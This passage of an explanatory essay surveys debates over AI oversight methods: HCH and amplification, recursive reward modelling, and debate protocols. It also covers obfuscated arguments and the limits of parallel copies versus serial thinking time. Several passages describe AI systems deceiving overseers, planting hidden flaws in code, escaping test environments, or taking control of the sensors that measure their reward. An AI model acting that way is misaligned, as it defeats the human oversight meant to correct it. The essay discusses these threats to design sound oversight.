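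Christiano replied that nobody has to absorb everything if the knowledge itself can be divided. He gave the example of a theory that reality is the only thing satisfying two constraints, A and B. One person could represent A and another could represent B. This would work well for checking whether a proposed design breaks either constraint. It is harder to see how the two people would discover something that follows only from A and B together, but they could ask other copies to look for such consequences and send each other partial results.

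Another commenter thought that some problems need too much information at every step to be divided into short pieces. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, keeps all its progress in one table. A new worker can pick up the table, carry out the next step and pass it on. But in creative science, the commenter could imagine one scientist after another spending a whole week digesting what others had done and then disappearing without adding anything.

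Christiano asked for particular examples of understanding that people could not divide. Yudkowsky had previously offered calculus, but Christiano thought it was a poor example because calculus has a formal system that many people can share. He thinks intuition mainly helps us reach conclusions faster than we would with the formal system, and that distillation can make up for the lost speed. This is a good reply for calculus as it exists today, but Yudkowsky's agents would have to invent the formal system first, and he doubts they could do that without the kind of understanding the system is supposed to replace.

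### Skills that nobody can write down

Some well-established skills are hard to pass on. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that someone may have learned a task through long practice, so that the ability is stored in the connections of their brain, and they may be able to use it only when looking at the same kind of material they practised on. Christiano accepted this as an obstacle.

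A doctor who has read 100,000 X-rays may notice that a lung looks wrong without being able to say why. If we divide the X-ray into a thousand small squares and show each square to a different copy of the doctor, they may all miss the problem, because no copy sees enough of the image to use the skill. This is a serious problem for the low-bandwidth overseer, but less of one for an ordinary short query, because a doctor with ten minutes can look at the whole image and use all of their experience.

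Christiano answers that the tree would have to learn the skill from scratch. The doctor learned it from X-rays and diagnoses, so a tree with access to similar records could work out its own rules for reading X-rays. He thinks amplification needs to arrive at a good way of learning from data as it comes in, but does not need to preserve everything people already know about the world. This replaces the original difficulty with the more general question of whether people who had never practised the task could work out together how to learn it. The tree also needs data, so if the records of the doctor's patients no longer exist, somebody has to collect new ones.

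Sudden insight is also hard to divide into short pieces. The usual example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who reportedly could hear a hard problem and immediately see that the answer must be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on). If he had no intermediate steps to report, there would be nothing to distribute among copies.

Christiano proposes to replace insight with search, in which some copies suggest a very large number of possible solutions and others check them. If each guess has a one in a million chance of being right, about 4.6 million independent guesses give a 99 percent chance that somebody finds the right idea. At 15 minutes per guess, this takes about 1.15 million hours of work, a lot for a company but very little for a tree of a billion people. Another commenter objected that people can't always list the possible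 solutions in an order that covers them all, and Christiano answered that they could choose at random. Neither method helps if the chance of guessing the right idea is practically zero, as it may be for people who lack the concepts needed to express it.

Checking the suggestions is also risky. A search through millions of candidates may find an answer that is wrong but very convincing to the people who check it, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. Christiano acknowledges the danger and proposes putting far more work into checking than into searching, so that the checkers are harder to fool. He leaves open whether the checking can itself be divided into small pieces.

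A search might even produce a theory that predicts the data well for reasons nobody understands. Such a theory could contain a process with its own aims, which predicts accurately until it has a chance to do something else. Christiano argues that this process would have to reason about how to deceive its overseers, and that they could catch it if they could divide up the work of understanding that reasoning. He expects this to be easier than the original task, because the overseers would need only the kinds of search that the process itself uses. If he is right, people do not need insight as long as they can reliably recognise a good answer.

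### The bottleneck at the top

Wentworth bases his argument on large organisations, which he has seen from the inside, and he once called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He thinks bureaucracies work badly mainly because good ways of splitting a problem are rare and people are not good at finding new ones. A common explanation is that people in them pursue their own interests, which copies of one person would not do, but Wentworth thinks most people in bureaucracies mean well.

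An engineer made the same argument from experience. He had worked on teams of about ten people who designed something none of them could have designed alone, but they had to explain things to each other constantly and ended up knowing largely the same things. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the software, or to realise that the customer needed something slightly different. He thought such a project would collapse if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

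One of Wentworth's critics replied that large companies obviously achieve things that individuals can't, often by giving different people different parts of the work. Wentworth agreed that many problems divide well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan for AI safety that relies on division needs every important subproblem to divide well. If a plan has 300 important subproblems and people can divide each one successfully 99 percent of the time, they have only about a 5 percent chance of dividing all of them successfully. This assumes that failures are independent and go unnoticed. The chance would be much higher if people in the tree could recognise a bad division and try another.

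Wentworth doubts that the tree would recognise it, because somebody at the top has to explain what they want and decide which answers to trust. If that person can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud, they probably can't tell who is good at identifying experts either, and the same problem recurs at each further step. The question may also be misleading, because a sentence in English captures only part of what the person has in mind, and adding more workers to the tree does not correct the resulting misunderstanding. Wentworth says this happens all the time in software engineering, where a manager explains a whole problem in reasonable detail and the programmers still solve the wrong one.

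Christiano suggested that a person who doesn't know how to approach a question can ask the copies. Wentworth asks why the copies' list of questions would be complete. If they ask further copies what to ask, the process has to stop with somebody, and he sees no reason that person would know what the others missed.

A defender of HCH replied that the person at the top does not have to divide the question. They could send it unchanged to a scientific community inside the tree, where many teams would try different approaches, criticise one another and often fail. Anyone unsure what the question meant could follow a pointer back to the person who asked it. More than 99 percent of the work could go into finding mistakes. The defender did not claim that such a tree could solve every problem, but saw no strong reason to expect it to return a wrong answer rather than an honest statement that it could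 not answer.

Wentworth answered that we could not learn by watching the tree work whether it was missing something important, since we would notice the omission only if we already knew about it. He admitted that the same is true of our own thinking, but we have no alternative to that. He therefore regards a faithful simulation of people reflecting for a long time as a special case, because it would do at least as well as they would have done anyway. Any departure from such a simulation needs an argument that it does not make people more likely to overlook things, and a tree of short-lived copies is a considerable departure.

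### Messages that spread, and copies that share goals

Wentworth also thinks a large tree would favour messages that are good at spreading. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores their question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, then adds a persuasive argument. The person above may believe it and pass it on, and so may the next. A false message can spread this way even if everyone is honest.

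In the ten-level tree described earlier, the bottom level has a billion people. If one in a million of them writes a message like this, there will be 1,000 such messages, and each must persuade eight people in succession to reach the person at the top. If each reader passes a message on 10 percent of the time, there is about a one in 100,000 chance that any of them gets there. If readers pass them on half the time, we should expect about four to arrive. A large tree therefore produces many such messages, from which its readers select the most persuasive, while a small tree would contain few or none. These figures assume that readers decide independently and don't check what they pass on. If they do check, the selection will favour true messages, but also any falsehoods that readers are bad at detecting.

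Wei Dai thought Wentworth was too quick to apply lessons from human organisations to HCH, because copies of one person share the same goals and the tree has unlimited free labour. Economic theories that explain why firms exist or why markets are inefficient generally assume that people have different interests. Dai said that most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear without that assumption. For example, copies who care only about the final answer would have no reason to claim more credit than they deserve, as everyone in a normal company does.

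Wentworth replied that credit assignment, or working out whose contributions caused a success or a failure, is difficult even when everyone wants the same thing. He had worked at startups with about 20 people, most of whom shared the company's goals, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. People also tend to defend their own answers by reflex, for example by ignoring evidence against them or blaming an error on somebody else's part of the work. Copies of a person would have the same reflexes, and answers from the copies who defended themselves most successfully would tend to get further up the tree.

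Another participant in the discussion described his group house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow, until they agreed that anyone could do what they liked if they paid the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Everyone was honest about their risks, but the charge still saved a great deal of negotiation because people could see from it how much their choices affected the others. Working that out is difficult even among people who trust each other.

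Dai accepted the example but did not think it settled the matter. The charge saved the housemates work, and a tree with unlimited free workers has less need to save work. He asked why shared goals and unlimited labour together would still not be enough. Wentworth's best answer is probably that the person at the top is the bottleneck, since extra labour can't help someone who doesn't know what to ask for or which answer to believe. Dai wasn't very confident in his own position and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth had not explained why human institutions are such a good guide to HCH.

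Rohin Shah gave another reason for optimism. Training every employee of a large company to follow a complicated procedure is expensive, but a developer can train one model and use it in every position in the tree. Wentworth found this convincing, but said that if a plan depended on it, researchers ought to make it central and test such procedures on people now. He was less impressed by Shah's point that 100 rounds of amplification, with two sub-questions each, would approximate an organisation of 2^100 members, because bureaucracies seem to him to get worse as they grow.

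Shah and Wentworth also imagined organisations of copies of themselves. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one, as long as they had time to develop a good way of working together. Wentworth thought a group of Wentworths would do fine, mainly because they would not use very many copies. He thought a larger society of them would probably refuse to form a bureaucracy and would instead work in small teams that met in person, with an online forum and rewards for solving problems. He would be much more hopeful if they could also run experiments. Like Yudkowsky, he objects far less to long-lived copies who can talk freely than to a tree of people who each answer one question.

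### Work that takes 25 years however many people help

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes the related argument that more human researchers working at the same time can't always replace years of work by a few. He is particularly concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

He illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose the problem needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, which extra people cannot shorten. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project completes all 900 person-years of the five-year pieces but brings dangerous AI forward by two years, the 25-year pieces will not be finished in time.

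Soares chose these numbers only for illustration. He thinks work based on observing AI systems is relatively easy to share among researchers, but work that needs new concepts is not. His examples of the second kind include Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed somebody to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic ideas. One reader objected that these examples all come from mathematics and theoretical science, and that engineering can move much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that researchers don't yet understand alignment well enough to treat it as an engineering problem.

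Soares believes that fields often make progress when a new generation learns the existing methods but is young enough to see the problem differently. So a person who thinks alone for 75 years might stay attached to their original ideas, while three people who each work for 25 years might not. His view supports giving people enough time to master a subject, but it doesn't show that one person should do all the work.

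Copies might also get around the limit by thinking faster. A model that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could finish work that would take a person 25 years in three months, if it did not have to wait for experiments. Epoch AI, in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that automated research could speed up in ways other than adding more researchers, such as each AI quickly becoming better at choosing what to work on. But a fast copy that works for 25 subjective years still has to think for a long time, and its developers would have to consider whether its values might change during that time.

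## The case that overseers need only check well, not think for long

Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Soares doubt that people working in short stretches can do the thinking that hard problems need. Other researchers would leave that thinking to AI systems and ask people only to judge the results. This approach is most closely associated with Jan Leike, who developed it at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. Leike (2022) listed AI help for human evaluators as one of the main parts of OpenAI's alignment plan.

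In 2023 Christiano contrasted Leike's approach with his own argument for amplification. His argument needs HCH to be good, meaning that a tree of short-lived copies has to reach answers we would want to rely on. Leike's approach depends instead on "claims about offense-defense between teams of weak agents and strong agents". If a team of weaker AI systems can reliably catch a stronger one that misbehaves, nobody has to reproduce what a person would conclude after years of thought. Leike wasn't sure exactly what Christiano meant, but he framed the issue similarly, asking whether a smart AI could get malicious code past a motivated human supervisor who has help from a similarly smart AI.

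Suppose the change to the bank's payment software contains 200 functions, and money goes missing only when two particular functions run together. There are 19,900 pairs, so a rater who spent one minute on each would need 332 hours. The system that planted the flaw needs to know about only one pair. An AI assistant that found that pair could show it to the rater in a few minutes. The rater's limited time therefore matters much less if the assistant is good at finding flaws and reports what it finds. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* warns that a model might still hide its deception from a stronger overseer, depending on how well the overseer can inspect what happens inside the model.

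### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling trains these assistants in stages. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) begins with the ordinary, one-stage version. A person gives feedback on what an AI agent does. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to get high scores from it. The person doesn't need to know how to do the task, as long as they can recognise when the agent has done it well.

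In the recursive version, people first train an agent A₁ on a task they can judge without help. A₁ then helps them judge the work of A₂, which has a harder task, and A₂ helps them judge A₃. An assistant might summarise a long document, look up background information or answer a question that the person has separated from the rest of the evaluation. Its task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate.

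One of the examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Grading a novel means reading all of it, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues give no times for this example, but we can estimate them for a novel of 120,000 words in 40 chapters and a person who reads 250 words a minute:

| Stage | What the person does for each judgment | Minutes |
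|---|---|---|
| Train A₁ to write notes on chapters | Reads a 3,000-word chapter and checks A₁'s notes on it | 15 |
| Train A₂ to write novels, with A₁'s help | Reads 3,000 words of notes, checks two 500-word passages and gives a score | 20 |
| Train A₂ without help | Reads the whole novel | 480 |

If each agent needs 10,000 judgments, the two stages with A₁ take about 5,800 hours of human time, compared with 80,000 without it. But the person depends on A₁ to mention everything important. If chapter 38 contradicts chapter 3 and A₁ writes its notes one chapter at a time, the person may miss the contradiction.

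Leike and colleagues recognise that if the person forgets to assess some aspect of the work, the new agent may do anything with that aspect. They suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for omissions. Wentworth's objection to HCH also applies to this proposal, because somebody still has to judge whether the second agent's list is complete.

They also leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. If each generation of assistants caught only 95 percent of the problems the previous generation would have caught, the assistants ten generations later would catch about 60 percent. Training several agents to look for one another's mistakes might prevent this. The person does a smaller share of the work at each stage, so they would find it harder to notice a decline on their own.

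### How a debate narrows a question

Debate uses competition between two AI systems to find the points that a human judge needs to check. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), each system answers the question before they start to argue. Only one can win the judge's verdict, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

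Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's last reply would have confidently chosen Alaska. So the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels certain earlier.

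The debate stays short even when a full explanation would be very long, because the debaters follow one line of argument and mention only a few of the facts that matter to the choice. A debater who abandons that line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses.

Irving and colleagues show how this works for a long calculation, using the example of counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, because she has counted 1,003 as a prime. Bob disagrees, so Alice has to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. They then divide that half in the same way:

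| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 97 and 76 | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | 38 and 38 | 769 to 1,024 |
| 3 | 769 to 1,024 | 19 and 19 | 897 to 1,024 |
| 4 | 897 to 1,024 | 8 and 11 | 961 to 1,024 |
| 5 | 961 to 1,024 | 5 and 6 | 993 to 1,024 |
| 6 | 993 to 1,024 | 2 and 4 | 993 to 1,008 |
| 7 | 993 to 1,008 | 1 and 1 | 1,001 to 1,008 |
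| 8 | 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 and 0 | 1,001 to 1,004 |
| 9 | 1,001 to 1,004 | 0 and 1 | 1,003 to 1,004 |
| 10 | 1,003 to 1,004 | 1 and 0 | 1,003 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 1,003 is prime. Bob points out that 17 × 59 = 1,003, which the judge can confirm in less than a minute. The judge has otherwise only had to check ten additions. A count up to about a billion would take 30 rounds. If Alice had given the correct total, she could have answered truthfully in every round, and Bob would have had no false claim to dispute.

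A debate about software can narrow in a similar way. Bob might claim that one function in the bank's code returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function line by line, and Bob disputes a line that calls a library, a package of code somebody else wrote. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the bank runs an older version that behaves differently. The judge only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the other 5,000 lines.

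Irving and colleagues suggest saving human time by training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and using it to judge most debates. If people judged one debate in a hundred at 20 minutes each, a million debates would take about 3,300 hours of human time instead of 333,000. The prediction model could be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

### When checking is easier than producing

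Both methods assume that it is often easier to evaluate a piece of work than to produce it. For example, a puzzle might ask for a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once, on a map where roads connect only some pairs of towns. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders, but anyone can check a proposed order by looking for 20 roads on the map. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method can solve every puzzle of this kind.

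Mathematical proofs come close to this ideal when they are written in a formal language, because a program such as Lean can then check every step. Code that people can run is also fairly easy to check, though less so than a formal proof. A failed test shows that the code is wrong, but passing tests show only that it works on the inputs tested. Finding a hidden flaw takes a search that may be harder than writing the code was.

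Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception to their assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone can answer "yes" when asked whether a bridge is safe, but confirming that answer may take months of engineering. They propose also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. But the explanation might be long or misleading, which would make it hard to check too.

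Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* offers encryption as another exception, because encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. An audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can verify a signature but only the holder of the secret key can easily make one. Leike thought the important question was whether checking is easier for the tasks we care about, and he claimed that it is for academic research, including alignment research.

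Peer review gives this claim some support, because scientists regularly assess papers they could not have written. But reviewers usually see a finished paper with results, and they can generally assume that its authors are not trying to deceive them. A research plan has no results yet, so judging whether it will produce useful ones may take the same understanding needed to devise a good plan. Soares says that this kind of thinking can take decades.

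Code can also be too dangerous to run before a reviewer approves it, because it might break out of its test environment. A reviewer who can't run the code loses most of what makes software easy to check. Leike asked whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it under this constraint, and left the question open.

Christiano generally prefers to evaluate proposed actions before anyone carries them out. A sufficiently capable AI system rewarded for good outcomes could get the highest reward by taking control of the sensors or computers that measure those outcomes. But overseers who judge only the proposal may lack information that the system has about the action's consequences, so they will turn down some good proposals. In 2023 he thought neither problem was severe yet, and expected developers to mix both kinds of feedback.

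Consequences that take years to appear are even harder to check. Leike and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Debate can expose a false claim about how quickly a species breeds, because the judge can look this up. If the two sides agree on all such facts but disagree about what the ecosystem will look like in 20 years, the debate may not end in a claim the judge can check.

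### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate worked because Bob knew in every round which half contained the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that debaters often don't know where the mistake is. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges and changed the rules to fix several problems. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and decide what it meant only after hearing the objection. Cross-examination prevents this by asking a separate copy of the debater, which has not seen the later statements, what the word means.

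They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false, but when his opponent divides the argument into ten parts, each looks equally plausible to him, so he can only guess which one to dispute. If this happens in six successive rounds, he has a one in a million chance of reaching the error.

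The judge can't accept Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Making the judge more confident in each small step doesn't help either, since nearly every step the judge might look at is true.

Prime numbers again provide an example. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁰⁰² by 1,003 leaves 990, which shows that 1,003 isn't prime without finding its factors, 17 and 59. A more reliable version of this test, called Miller–Rabin, takes a computer very little time even for a number with 600 digits. But if the number is the product of two large, randomly chosen primes, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find those primes. A widely used form of encryption depends on this difficulty.

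Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters have run the test and know that she is wrong, but Bob doesn't know which range to challenge. He could still refute her by showing the judge the test. In a dispute about a research plan or a large program, there may be no equivalent test, and Bob may have only a strong impression that something is wrong.

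Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an important limitation of amplification as well as debate. A person in an amplification tree also relies on a conclusion that other workers have assembled from many parts, and may have no way to find the part that is wrong. In 2023 Christiano still considered the problem a large part of why neither method is likely to work for arbitrarily capable systems without major new ideas, but he saw little sign that it was a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than people.

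Leike said there had never been good reason to expect these methods to scale indefinitely. He thought that, together with other techniques, they would contribute much to aligning AI systems that do research at roughly human level. He did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle to this for some time. A critic in the same discussion asked why outsiders should have to prove the plan would fail when the laboratories had not shown it would work.

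### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a judge then needs to examine only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. Alice writes the argument, Bob points to a step he claims is wrong, and the human judges that step. An honest debater needs only moderately more computation than it takes to carry out the reasoning, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

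One of their examples is a legal contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. A person with enough time could read every sentence, but doing so for every training example would be far too expensive. In the debate, a rater would see the same small number of sentences even if the contract were ten times as long.

This result assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. For cases where people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

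The number of human judgments now depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in individual judgments. If the chance of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the chance of a final "yes" must change by less than K × δ. The number of judgments grows with K², so doubling K quadruples that number. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps in the argument, and the method saves no human effort.

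The number of human judgments the protocol requires doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. When K is 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because it has to detect differences of one part in 600 between Alice's prediction and the raters' verdicts. These constants make the proof work and are not a practical recommendation. About 290 raters would be enough to estimate a 75 percent rate to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

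The result also requires the AI systems to predict human judgments very accurately, and it covers only arguments that a person could have checked in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version of a computation may be far too long for an AI to write, even if a version that another AI could check is short. Alice then has to state the argument in large pieces and expand only the disputed ones, so the problem of obfuscation returns.

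### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses the claim whose estimate she thinks is furthest from the truth, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. A human judges only the last and smallest claim.

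Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob can say that each is 90 percent likely to be true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, the error falls to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

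Bob also must not be able to win by doubting everything. Suppose Alice's claim is true and he gives it a 20 percent chance. If he then gives high probabilities to the smaller claims that support it, his estimates are inconsistent, and Alice earns a reward for having said that 20 percent was too low. If he keeps his estimates low, she can follow one of the true claims down to the last round, where the human confirms it. The rewards increase each round, so catching Bob at the end makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

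This works only if Alice can answer all the smaller questions correctly and her argument is not too sensitive to errors in her answers. The second condition, called ρ-stability, requires that if each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before her claim failed, which gives ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 100 steps is much less stable. Each step could have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, with exactly one step always wrong, so ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

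The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when they are correct and both debaters know this. Bob does not need stability to defeat a false argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the protocol as erring on the side of safety. The guarantee also holds only on average, not for every question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

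Each debate ends with one small human judgment, but training needs many debates before the rewards become informative. Suppose again that each debate has six rounds of ten claims. If Bob guesses, he finds a single hidden error about once in a million debates. With ρ = 4, the rate for prover-estimator debate is about once in 4⁶, or 4,096, debates, ignoring constant factors. At ten minutes per judgment, human time falls from about 167,000 hours to 680. If all ten claims must be true for the conclusion to hold, ρ is 10 and there is no saving.

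The theorem guarantees that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. The proof builds the strategy by repeatedly comparing Bob's estimates with the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The bound on how much computation Bob needs also grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. For ten claims, it includes a factor of about a billion.

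### How little the judge has to look at

More recently, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This holds for everything that debate can efficiently decide, a class that complexity theorists call PSPACE/poly.

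The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob gives the position of one he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, his message is 20 bits long. The judge reads that message, the result of the step and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a computation with a billion steps, the judge would read only ten more bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't read many fewer bits than this if the answer depends on every part of the input.

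These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the mistake is and obfuscation can't arise. Nobody has yet shown that debates between real language models need so little reading, and the paper lists this as an open question. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of human effort when the last step is a judgment, because deciding whether a study has a serious flaw may take an afternoon.

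*How to Avoid Debate (2026)* studies related protocols that use a single AI system instead of two competing ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate (2025)* describes how theory and experiments on debate could together support the claim that a particular system is safe. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this larger argument still has many gaps.

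One of these gaps is the reliability of the human at the end. Suppose an honest Alice writes an argument with 1,000 correct steps, and a judge with ten minutes per step would get 990 of them right. The judge would be wrong about a random step only 1 percent of the time. But a dishonest Bob chooses the step, and if he can predict the judge's mistakes, he will always choose one of the ten the judge would get wrong. Adding raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, which is one reason human biases are a concern for debate, as the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases (2026)* suggests. Giving the judge an hour for that step might help, and would take far less time than spending an hour on each of the thousand.

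## Whether more copies can replace more time in theory

Defenders of HCH and their critics disagree about whether adding more copies of a judge can replace giving the judge more time. Part of that question is mathematical, and the answer depends on whether the copies work alone, vote or use one another's answers.

### Copies who work alone

Suppose a copy with limited time has a probability p of solving a problem, and anyone can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, n copies all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

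1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 copies and 99 percent with 459. If each copy has no chance, adding more copies doesn't help. Christiano's proposal to replace insight with a very large search therefore needs each copy to have some chance of success. Yudkowsky offers Hessian-free optimisation as a case where that chance is practically zero.

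p falls quickly when a solution needs several correct choices in a row. If there are 20 choices between two options, and a guesser can't tell until the end whether any choice was right, the chance of getting them all right is about one in a million. Someone who finds out after each choice whether it was right will make at most 20 mistakes before reaching the solution.

Copies of one person may also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the person once learned the trick a problem requires. If they did, each copy independently has a 2 percent chance of solving it. If they didn't, no copy can. One copy still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is only 43 percent, and no number of copies will bring it above 50 percent.

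### Averages and votes

When nobody can recognise the right answer, a program has to combine the copies' answers. Suppose the copies estimate how many weeks a project will take, and their errors are zero on average. The variance, written σ², is the average squared error of one copy. The correlation r measures how far the copies' errors agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if every copy makes the same error. The sum of n errors has n variance terms, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of copies, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

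σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term disappears as n grows, but the first does not, so the variance never falls below r times that of one copy. If a single copy's typical error is 10 weeks, the typical error of the average is:

| Correlation r | 10 copies | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 weeks | 1.0 week | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| 0.3 | 6.1 weeks | 5.5 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
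| 0.5 | 7.4 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 7.1 weeks |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, unlimited copies are no better than 3.3 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation for copies of one person, but it is probably high on questions where the person has a settled wrong belief.

Voting has a similar limit, since it corrects occasional slips but confirms any mistake the person usually makes.

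### Work that has to happen in order

Extra workers can also save time without improving anyone's answer. Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the most they can save. If a fraction s of a task has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, the task goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10 percent of the work is strictly serial, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers finish 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast. A project that would take one person ten years will therefore take at least a year. Ten working years contain 120,000 periods of ten minutes, so to finish the same project in ten minutes, the serial part would have to be less than one part in 120,000. Cotra's house search comes fairly close, because its longest chain of steps takes 3.75 of about 39,000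 hours of work.

The law doesn't determine which tasks have a large serial part. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, for groups of language models in which each model holds one part of a long input. They proved that a group can't reduce the total amount of work by more than a constant factor, because a single model could take turns playing every member. Whether a group can save time depends on the task.

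When a long list is split among many models, looking up one entry takes only one message, from the model that holds it to the manager. Deciding whether a string of a million digits contains an odd number of ones takes one model about a million steps. A thousand models can each count the ones in their own stretch and combine the results in pairs, which takes roughly 1,010 steps and about a thousand messages. But to answer a question such as "Who is the friend of Anna's boss?", the group must find the boss before it can ask about the friend. In the worst case, a question with k such links takes about k rounds however many models there are, at least if each model can take in only one message at a time.

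Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a group of models can't save much time without exchanging more messages. If a group can solve a task with a fixed number of messages, however long the input is, then a single model can also solve it in a fixed number of steps.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

Developers of language models can choose between more time and more copies. For the same total number of tokens (words or parts of words), they can have a model write one long chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer, or write many short ones and take a vote. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that carry out a fixed number of layers of computation for each token they produce. Writing out its reasoning lets a transformer do more serial work, because each token can depend on all the earlier ones.

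Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared more copies with more time on a map-reading task. The model receives a list of roads between numbered towns, a starting town and two destinations, only one of which is reachable. It has to say which one.

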